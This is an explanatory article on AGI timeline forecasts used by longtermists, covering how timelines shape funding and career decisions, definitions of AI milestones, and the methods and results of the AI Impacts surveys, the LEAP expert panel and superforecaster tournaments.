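# AGI timeline estimates among longtermists and the published sources behind them

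## What a timeline estimate is and why longtermists want one

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work. A careful estimate assigns a probability to every year, but in conversation people often give a single date or just call their timeline "short" or "long".

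Longtermism is the view that improving the far future should be one of the main moral priorities of people alive now. Longtermists hold that people in distant centuries matter as much as people today, that there may be vastly more of them, and that what we do now can predictably affect their lives. AGI matters on this view because it might end human civilisation or set its direction for a very long time. People who aren't longtermists also have ordinary reasons to care about AGI if they think the danger falls within this century.

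"The longtermist community" is a loose name for several groups, including philanthropic funders, career advisers, AI safety researchers and people who forecast AI progress. Not everyone in these groups would accept the label. The largest funder among them is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its grantees include Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

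### Decisions that depend on the date

Career advice is the clearest example. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, and would do little or no new work on careers in other fields. One reason it gave was that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade. It also suggested that readers ask whether their actions fit their own best-guess timelines, and whether to favour work that produces results sooner. A student choosing between a six-year doctorate and a job in AI policy is betting on when AGI will arrive, whether or not they realise it.

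Funders face the same question about what to support. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* seeks founders for ambitious AI safety projects, on the grounds that the world is not ready for AI that transforms society. A new organisation needs time to hire people and become effective, so a grant to start one is worth more if AGI is ten years away than if it is one year away.

How fast to spend is the decision for which people have worked out the dependence in numbers. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagined a single funder who divides money between safety research and influence over AI developers, and who earns interest on whatever remains. Both kinds of spending build "preparedness", and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. Leaving aside a discount for other catastrophes, the funder tries to maximise

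P(good outcome) = ∫ p(t) · s(t) dt

where p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t, and s(t) is the chance that it goes well given the preparedness built up by then. The timeline is p(t), and it enters as a whole curve. With a middling assumption about how hard safety is, the best average rate for the years 2022 to 2030 came out at about 30% of capital a year if even odds of AGI fell in 2030, 12% if they fell in 2040, and 10% if they fell in 2050. Cook and Corlouer put the community's actual rate at the time at no more than 3%.

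*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a simpler model, which it describes as a toy, and arrives at much lower spending rates. The model recommends spending 5% a year for a timeline of one decade, a peak of 3% a year for even odds of AGI around 2050, and nothing for the first 50 years of a century-long timeline. Both models support faster spending when timelines are shorter, but they differ about sixfold on the rate for a short timeline, and their results depend heavily on assumptions about diminishing returns and the difficulty of safety. Cook and Corlouer even found cases where a funder with a 2030 timeline should save. If no affordable effort could make much difference by 2030, the money does more good in the less likely worlds where AGI comes late.

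The size of the budget may vary with the timeline. Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, given how much AI safety money comes from people whose wealth is tied to AI. One commenter thought such a loss might be tolerable, because money for safety would also be worth less if AI had stalled.

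Some writers think the date gets too much attention. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, advise planners to prepare for a range of AI futures, much as defence planners prepare for a war they consider unlikely. They add that people who accept the same forecast can still make different decisions because their values and constraints differ. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than an early arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback should AGI come later. This is good advice against fixing on one year, but planners still need probabilities. A foundation with limited money has to divide it between the early case and the late case, and the sensible division depends partly on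 how likely each one is.

### Median, quartile and mode

Forecasters usually draw a timeline as a cumulative probability curve. The horizontal axis shows the date, and the height of the curve at any date is the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. The curve never falls. It need not reach 100%, because the milestone may never arrive.

Here is an invented forecast, with time counted in years from the day the forecaster makes it.

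| Year | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 12% | 17% |
| 3 | 8% | 25% |
| 4 | 7% | 32% |
| 5 | 6% | 38% |
| 6 | 5% | 43% |
| 7 | 4% | 47% |
| 8 | 3% | 50% |
| 9 to 24 | 25% in total | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% in total | |

The mode is the single most likely year, here year 2. The median is the point at which the cumulative chance reaches 50%, here the end of year 8. The quartiles are the points at which it reaches 25% and 75%, here the ends of years 3 and 24. This distribution is right-skewed, meaning that the probability is concentrated in the early years and declines slowly over many later ones. The same person can therefore consistently say that AGI is most likely to arrive in year 2 and that it has an even chance of arriving by the end of year 8. The average can't be used here because a forecast that leaves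 some chance of "never" has no finite average date.

Skew also affects how a forecast changes over time. Suppose eight years pass without the milestone arriving, and the forecaster learns nothing else. Half the original probability remains, and half of that falls between then and the end of year 24. Her median was eight years away at the start and is now sixteen years away, although she has not changed her underlying views.

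Newspapers have confused the mode of a timeline forecast with its median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, published a scenario in which AI overtakes human experts in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. When the group behind the scenario released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported the difference as a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected to the comparison but conceded that the group had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The new figure was the date the model gives when every input takes its median value, which can differ noticeably from the median of many simulated runs.

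An "all-things-considered" forecast is what a person believes after adjusting a model's output for whatever the model leaves out. A conditional forecast applies only if something else is true. For example, the forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) are conditional on nobody substantially and deliberately slowing AI development.

### "AGI" covers several events

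The forecasters at the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) have largely given up "AGI" as a precise term and keep it as a vague name for a bundle of milestones. Six milestones come up repeatedly in the forecasting literature. The description of the Automated Coder below follows Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and those of the next two research milestones follow Lifland and colleagues. For transformative AI and superintelligence, AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI, and superintelligence?* credits Holden Karnofsky and Nick Bostrom respectively. From easiest to hardest, very roughly:

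- Automated Coder (AC): AI that a leading AI company would keep even at the price of laying off all its human software engineers.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): AI that such a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Transformative AI: AI whose effect on the world is at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
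- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, in the version that the AI Impacts surveys use.
- Superintelligence: an intellect far beyond human performance in practically every field.

The order of the middle milestones is arguable. HLMI is placed after TED-AI because it covers physical work as well as thinking. Transformative AI is hard to place because it is defined by its effects, not by the abilities that would produce them. Sources can also use the same acronym differently. An older survey used "HLMI" for machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar. The time between milestones is uncertain too. An SAR could take over the work of building better AI, and TED-AI might then follow within months, or progress might stall until developers get more computing power.

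Sarma and colleagues separate three events that a single date can conflate: when a capable system first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. The lag may be shorter for AI, since software spreads faster and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, an AI researcher who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

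For a longtermist, the most important date may instead be the "Point of No Return", which Mowshowitz lists among the things people might be timing. After that point, human decisions can no longer change how events play out. It could come before visible economic change, and it is the date that matters to a funder who wants to know how long grants can still help. But it is very hard to observe, so most published forecasts use capability milestones.

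### What the sources measure

In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours wishes there were experts who could say when AGI will arrive, but concludes that there are only groups of experts with different weaknesses.

The most direct method is to ask people. Surveys and panels record beliefs, so their value depends on who answers. AI researchers know the technology, but someone can publish good papers on one kind of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the whole field. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, but they know less about the technology, and nobody knows how far skill at predicting next year's elections carries over to an event without precedent.

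Prediction platforms and betting markets also collect beliefs, but they reward accuracy with points or money and update daily. Their questions need answers that someone can check, so they tend to cover targets narrower than AGI. People who bet on a distant date must also leave their money locked up for years. Some economists look at interest rates instead, reasoning that investors who expected a transformed economy would borrow and save differently.

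In a compute model, the modeller estimates how much computation AGI would take, often using the human brain as a reference point, and then projects when better chips, larger budgets and better algorithms will make that amount affordable. The trends in chips and spending can be measured, but the amount of computation AGI would take is an assumption.

Trend extrapolation starts with a measure of current AI systems, such as the length of the tasks they complete, the revenue they earn, or how much they speed up AI research. The forecaster extends the trend until it reaches a threshold that stands for AGI, and choosing that threshold takes judgement. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of its own model, Daniel Kokotajlo wondered whether it would be enough for AI to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person a month, or whether the tasks would have to take a person 100 years.

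Longtermists also publish personal forecasts, which combine all of these with intuition. They are useful records of what informed people believe, but they should not count as additional evidence alongside the surveys and trends they draw on.

### "My timelines are short"

If a grantmaker says her timelines are short but gives no number, she may mean a median, a mode, or a one-in-ten chance alarming enough to plan around. She may be thinking of an Automated Coder or of superintelligence, and she may or may not be assuming that governments leave AI development alone. The meaning of "short" also shifts over time. In 2022, Cook and Corlouer called a 2030 median short and a 2050 median long. Someone who uses "short" the same way in December 2026 could still mean 2030, now only about three years away, or could mean eight years from now, which is 2034.

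A longtermist funder's spending is only a rough guide to her AGI timeline. If she spends 5% of her capital a year, the Effective Altruism Forum toy model would imply that her median is a decade away. In Cook and Corlouer's model, roughly the same rate suits a funder in 2022 who expects AGI around 2050 and thinks safety is hard. To find a published figure that could stand in for her view, we need to know at least which milestone she means and how likely she thinks it is by some date.

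## Surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts

The claim that AI researchers expect human-level AI around the middle of the century usually comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran this survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In its best-known result, from October 2023, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. In the same round, answers to a question about almost the same thing gave a 50% chance by 2116.

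### Who takes part

AI Impacts selects experts by where they have published rather than by reputation. For the 2023 round, the team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. The earlier rounds drew on NeurIPS and ICML alone. Grace gives the details in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods. The team sent about 20,000 invitations in 2023, and 15% of the people contacted answered at least one question. The team offered payments of about $50, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people would not accept or decline because of their views on AI risk.

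To fit in more questions, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of them. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI, and 774 others answered the one about "full automation of labor".

### How three answers become a curve

A respondent who gets a timing question supplies three pairs, each matching a probability with a number of years. Half the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fill in the years. The other half see three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and fill in the probabilities. To turn the pairs into a full curve, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Its density at t years after the survey is

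f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

where k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The curve has a long tail to the right. It has only two adjustable numbers for three answers, so the fit is usually approximate.

They then averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the milestone has arrived by time t, the group's probability is

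F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. This is not the date that a typical respondent would name as her median. Take two invented respondents whose curves both have k = 1, one with a median of 10 years and the other with a median of 100. Their averaged curve reaches 50% after about 26 years, when the first person's curve stands at 84% and the second's at 16%. The midpoint between their medians is 55 years.

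The fitting also produces dates that respondents never gave. If a respondent answers 10% within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 50, the fitted gamma curve reaches 50% between 65 and 70 years out, even though she gave no estimate for any period beyond 50 years. Every gamma curve also eventually reaches 100%, so the method cannot represent the view that the milestone may never arrive. These limitations matter little for near dates but a great deal for 2116, which was 93 years away.

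Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined these choices for AI Impacts. When he pooled the answers about tasks with those about occupations, he got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Averaging the two published curves equally would give at least 25% by 2048, since the HLMI curve alone has passed 50% by then. Part of the difference therefore probably comes from how he fitted or combined the individual answers, rather than from pooling.

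### The rounds from 2016 to 2024

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. (AI Impacts first published the 2022 figure as 2059, or 37 years away, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*) The wider sample does not explain the drop, because respondents from the four added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. Chance also looks like a poor explanation, because among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, a drop that large would be very unlikely if opinion had not changed (p = 0.0001).

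Expectations for nearer milestones changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 specific tasks in both rounds, such as folding laundry or translating speech. The 50% dates moved earlier by one year on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 moving later. There was less room for change because respondents expected most of these tasks within a decade.

An older result suggests that not every shift in such an average reflects news about AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a related 2019 survey in which researchers who were new to the exercise gave 2060 as their 50% date. Those who had already answered in 2016 moved their date back from 2062 to 2076, against the later trend toward earlier dates.

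The 2023 curve gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, and 80,000 Hours puts its 25% point in the early 2030s. A funder who plans around the first quarter of the probability would therefore see much more urgency than one who reads only the median. The narrow band around the curve in the published chart can also mislead. It shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, and it is narrower than in 2022 because more people took part. Individual forecasts still ranged from the next few years to centuries away.

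The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. By these estimates, superintelligence could arrive decades after HLMI, so the HLMI date could be much too early for someone whose main concern is superintelligence.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests a further move towards earlier dates. 80,000 Hours had already guessed that the researchers surveyed in 2023 would give earlier dates by 2025. The 2024 sample was smaller than the 2023 one. If the team again invited at least 20,000 people, at most 8% replied, about half the 2023 rate, which would make selection bias a bigger concern. Quoting 2047 as researchers' current view is a mistake in any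 case, because the figure is based on opinions from more than three years ago.

### All tasks against all occupations

HLMI concerns every task, whereas full automation of labour arrives when machines could be built that do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet in all three rounds in the table, the 50% date for full automation is more than sixty years after the one for HLMI.

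Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to deployment, arguing that full automation requires the technology to exist and businesses to adopt it. But for both milestones, Grace and colleagues told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." 80,000 Hours wonders whether respondents imagined humans keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even if machines did everything better. But the instructions also told respondents to leave aside work in which being human is itself an advantage. Either explanation could still be right, but only if many respondents ignored the instructions.

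Grace and colleagues say they don't know why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). One of the two differences they name in how they presented the questions is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so a respondent who feared a war or a collapse might give a later date for full automation.

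By 2037 the full-automation curve reaches 10%, while the HLMI curve has already passed 25%. If the two milestones were the same event, respondents would need to see at least a 60% chance of a disruption that stops progress before 2037 to reduce 25% to 10%. Few researchers can have been that pessimistic about the next fourteen years, so by this rough test the no-disruption condition can explain at most a small part of the gap.

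The other difference is what people were asked first. Before giving a date for full automation, they estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well lead someone to give a later date for all jobs.

This probably contributes, but respondents were already giving late dates before they reached the hardest job. The median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's work by 2033 and 10% by 2043, according to 80,000 Hours. The HLMI curve passes 25% in the early 2030s, even though HLMI must include AI research among its tasks. The comparison is not exact, because the AI researcher figures are medians and the HLMI curve is an average, which a minority with very short timelines can pull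 upwards. Still, it suggests that people become more cautious when they think about a whole job. Perhaps they picture a task as something short and well-defined, and a job as years of handling whatever comes up.

Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines less directly. They asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it, then projected that rate forward, assuming no acceleration. The median projection reached human level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation, which is some reason to trust the HLMI answer more, though not a strong one, because reaching human level in one area, such as computer vision, is easier than reaching it in all of them.

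The 2047 date comes from the HLMI question, one of the two questions about human-level AI, and anyone who cites it as the researchers' date should say so. Even the HLMI question may set a higher bar than many people mean by AGI because it includes physical work, as Mowshowitz objected in *AI Impacts Survey*. Researchers who expect robotics to lag would presumably give an earlier date for AI that does only cognitive work.

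### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

The two ways of asking for the three pairs also produce different answers. In 2023, people who filled in years for fixed probabilities put the 50% date for HLMI at 2040, 17 years away, while people who filled in probabilities for fixed years put it at 2057, 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned people to the two versions at random, so the groups should have held the same views. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

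The gap between the versions is larger than the 13-year drop that drew so much attention. Even so, the fixed-years version, which gave the later forecast, was 34 years, still shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the gap is not a fluke of one sample.

The curve-fitting may partly explain the result for full automation, since the 50% date lies far beyond the last year that respondents saw. It is a poor explanation for the HLMI result, because 34 years falls inside the usual 50-year range.

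Grace and colleagues treat the gap as a framing effect, meaning that different wordings of the same question get different answers, but they do not explain its cause. Respondents who must name a year for a 90% chance may in effect accept that HLMI is coming and fit the other two dates in before it. Those who must give a probability for HLMI within 20 years can choose a low number, and can do the same for 50 years if they doubt it will ever happen. If this explanation is right, the fixed-year version captures some doubt that the other version suppresses, but neither shows how respondents would answer after seeing both. Averaging the two is a reasonable compromise, but the resulting estimate of 2047 is no more precise than the range from 2040 to 2057.

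### Who is missing, and whether researchers can forecast

Only 15% of invited researchers took part, so people with strong views about advanced AI may have been more likely to reply. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that this response rate is normal for a survey of this size. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that suggests a rate of around 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited, and another recent survey of AI researchers that had a 4% response rate. She also argues that few people can have been reacting to the subject matter, since 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

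In her best check, respondents who had given little thought to such machines gave the same median extinction risk, 5%, as the whole sample. This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the survey's risk figures. It is weaker evidence about the dates, because a researcher can expect AGI soon without worrying about it, and such a researcher might also be eager to fill in a survey on AI progress.

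People who took their first degree in Asia responded at only 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI sooner than others did, so a sample representative in this respect would have given a somewhat earlier date. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the survey to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to avoid the consequences they expected from this kind of research, but twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show why people generally declined.

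A representative sample of researchers might still forecast badly. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and some milestones, such as writing simple Python code, have already arrived earlier than the survey predicted. Grace adds that individual answers differ so widely that most must be far off, although the average could still be good. She defends the survey by arguing that policy depends on guesses about AI whether or not anyone writes them down, and that the stated guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. That is a fair case for running the survey, but it gives no reason to prefer the survey's dates to those of people with a forecasting record, whom the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions alongside AI experts.

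### The AAAI question about scaling

Sceptics of short timelines often cite a different survey, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in 2025. In it, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. This question didn't ask when AGI would arrive, so the result doesn't show that three-quarters of researchers expect it to be far away.

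But the question was about a method, not a date. A researcher who thinks that larger versions of today's systems will fall short may still expect someone to find the missing idea within three years, or within fifty. She could belong to the 76% and still give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, or by 2030. Her answer also depends on what she counts as a "current approach". Researchers might disagree, for example, about whether a model that learns to reason through trial and error is a new method.

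The result bears more directly on forecasts that extend present trends. If progress needs a new idea, a steady trend is a weaker guide to when AGI will arrive, unless the trend already reflects a regular supply of new ideas. The 76% can't be turned into a timeline because AAAI did not ask how long the missing ideas will take, or how likely they are to come at all.

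## Panels of experts and superforecasters

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has put questions about AI to the same group of people, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), roughly every month. AI Impacts paid its respondents only for taking part, but LEAP's members can also win prizes for accuracy, and some have already shown that they can forecast. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, a median date of 2050.

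### Who sits on LEAP

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) tried to recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. The first three survey waves included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The team found them through citation counts, top-rated conference papers, work on leading AI models and the staff lists of policy institutes. It also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament, mainly on geopolitics, run by a US intelligence research agency.

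Each wave has five or six questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus any prizes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

As with the AI Impacts surveys, the people who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which belief in near-term AGI is common, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Employees of top AI labs, who may also expect AGI early, made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, so the two imbalances probably bias the results in opposite directions. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers so that respondents matched invitees on these traits and others, such as age and experience, and the main results barely changed. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as how seriously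 an economist took AGI before being invited.

LEAP's headline figures are medians. For an uncertain quantity, each panelist usually gives a 25%, a 50% and a 75% value, and the institute reports the median answer to each. The quartiles therefore describe how unsure a typical expert is, and they leave out how much experts disagree with one another. To capture both, Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers and pool the curves. If expert i's curve has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the variance of the pooled curve is

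total variance = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

Across the questions in the first three waves, each expert's own uncertainty (the first term) accounted for 49% of the total variance, and disagreement between experts (the second term) accounted for 51%. If the variance in AGI dates split the same way, the standard deviation of the whole panel's views would be about 1.4 times that of a typical expert.

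Using medians also affects comparisons with AI Impacts, whose 2047 date comes from averaged curves. A minority with very short timelines has little effect on a median, so the two sources could give dates several years apart even if their respondents held identical views.

### The AGI question in Wave 8

The institute asked its panelists about AGI dates between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in LEAP's eighth wave. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

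- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

This bar is lower than that of HLMI, the AI Impacts milestone, because it leaves out physical work and the last tenth of each job, and because the AI may cost more than a person. It is still demanding, since a system that surpassed the best programmers, lawyers and biologists would fall short if it did badly in a single desk job. The system must also be on sale, so a government restriction on its release could delay AGI in LEAP's sense after a company had built a capable enough system. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a report on the next wave, the median expert gave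 a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert put the chance of this happening at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median date of 2047. Both median dates assume agreement before 2100, so the unconditional dates, which include the 20% chance of no agreement by then, are later.

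Both groups expected much faster progress on software. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they would take a human expert and measures how long a task AI can complete. The median expert expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. The experts expected AI to manage tasks of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and the superforecasters 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

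Experts thus expect most of the wait for AGI to come after AI can do a day's programming work. Someone with short timelines might accept LEAP's 2030 date for that milestone and still reject 2050 for AGI. The disagreement would be about how long AI takes to progress from programming to every other desk job, and perhaps about whether AI that programs well will speed up that progress.

### Rising expectations since 2025

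Wave 8 repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will matter by 2040. Panelists divided their probability among the ten levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture at level 9 (a technology of the millennium), and the rise of humans at level 10.

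Among people who answered in both waves, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. In the first wave, superforecasters most often chose a technology of the decade as the most likely outcome. Nine months later, they most often chose a technology of the century. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one level.

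In Wave 8, the average expert gave a combined 35% to levels 9 and 10, which mean AI at least as important as agriculture within 14 years. Such an AI would presumably be AGI or close to it. The 35% is slightly at odds with the typical expert's 25% chance of AGI by 2039, which already assumes that AGI comes this century. However, the 35% is an average, while the AGI date is a median.

People can also expect AI to have a large impact without fearing it. Most experts (57.5%) and superforecasters (69.8%) thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

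The impact question was the first that the institute had repeated, so LEAP has no earlier AGI date to compare with 2050. The next two waves didn't produce a newer one. The institute asked about risks in Wave 9 and about health, growth and life satisfaction in Wave 10. For many of those questions, it told panelists to assume either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, which closed on 7 July 2026.

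### Forecasting what the panel will say

LEAP's panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI would arrive. The institute uses this measure because experts may still disagree in 2030 or 2050 about whether AGI has arrived, but anyone can count the panel's votes.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal criticised a similar question from the first wave. Murphy and colleagues had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the question was what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030, and at least one superforecaster later said that he had misread it. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the error did not affect its main findings.

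titotal's arithmetic shows how far the two kinds of answer can diverge. Suppose a panelist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks the panel will recognise rapid progress 90% of the time when it happens, and will wrongly see it 20% of the time when it doesn't. Her probability that the panel votes "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

which is half as high again as her probability of rapid progress itself.

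The Wave 8 question avoids confusing percentages of people with probabilities, but the answers still combine a belief about AI with a belief about how the panel will judge it. A forecast date is therefore probably later than the date the forecaster expects AGI. If a majority of the panel takes three years to be convinced, a forecast of 2050 implies AGI in 2047. The forecast date could also be too early, if panelists in 2035 apply the definition loosely to an impressive system that fails in a few occupations.

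Ezra Karger, who leads the project, defended asking panelists to predict their peers' answers. He gave titotal the example of a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking this person what his peers will say still produces useful information, and the institute can reward him for getting it right. This works well for a question that closes in 2030 but less well for AGI, because the institute has only promised to run surveys for at least three years, and a panelist who says 2050 has little reason to expect a reward. titotal suggested asking people directly what they believe and adding a question about the panel for scoring, which would take a few minutes and remove most of the doubt.

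### Two earlier forecasts, nineteen years apart

Before LEAP, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 forecasting and trying to persuade one another. They stopped on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One question was when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as an AI, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play or less. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, according to Rose Hadshar's write-up of the timeline results with the institute. The experts' median was 2046.

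80,000 Hours puts the superforecasters' 25% date at 2048. That is presumably an interpolation, since the forecasters gave only 5%, 50% and 95% dates.

The forecasts depended heavily on the milestone. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a comparably deep transformation. Fewer than half of them had answered the question about the four-part test, but the gap between the forecasts is too wide for the difference in respondents to be the likely explanation. They seem to have thought that a system could pass those tests long before it could take over people's work.

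Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with an excellent record, was far more confident of an early date. On 21 January 2023 its members discussed when an AI would pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who had experts to help. Samotsvety (2023) published the answers of eight forecasters. On average they gave a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. (80,000 Hours quotes about 28% for 2030.) The dates by which they gave a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060, with a mean of 2041 and a median of 2038. Two late answers pull the mean up.

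Samotsvety's average even-odds date is 19 years earlier than the tournament superforecasters' median. The 25% dates, 2029 and 2048, are also 19 years apart.

### Why the two groups differed

ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, but it cannot explain the whole gap. Samotsvety (2022), an earlier forecast published that September, gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. The tournament's superforecasters gave 5% by 2035 and about 25% by 2048, so their estimate for late 2042 must have been near 15%. Samotsvety's estimate was therefore already about twice theirs before ChatGPT. By January it had risen to just over 50%, so roughly half of the final gap opened in those four months.

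Definitions don't explain much of the difference between the two groups' forecasts either. The groups answered different questions, although 80,000 Hours treats them as the same, and Samotsvety's looks at least as hard to satisfy. An AI that could match a well-informed person with expert advisers would probably also pass the tournament's two-hour test.

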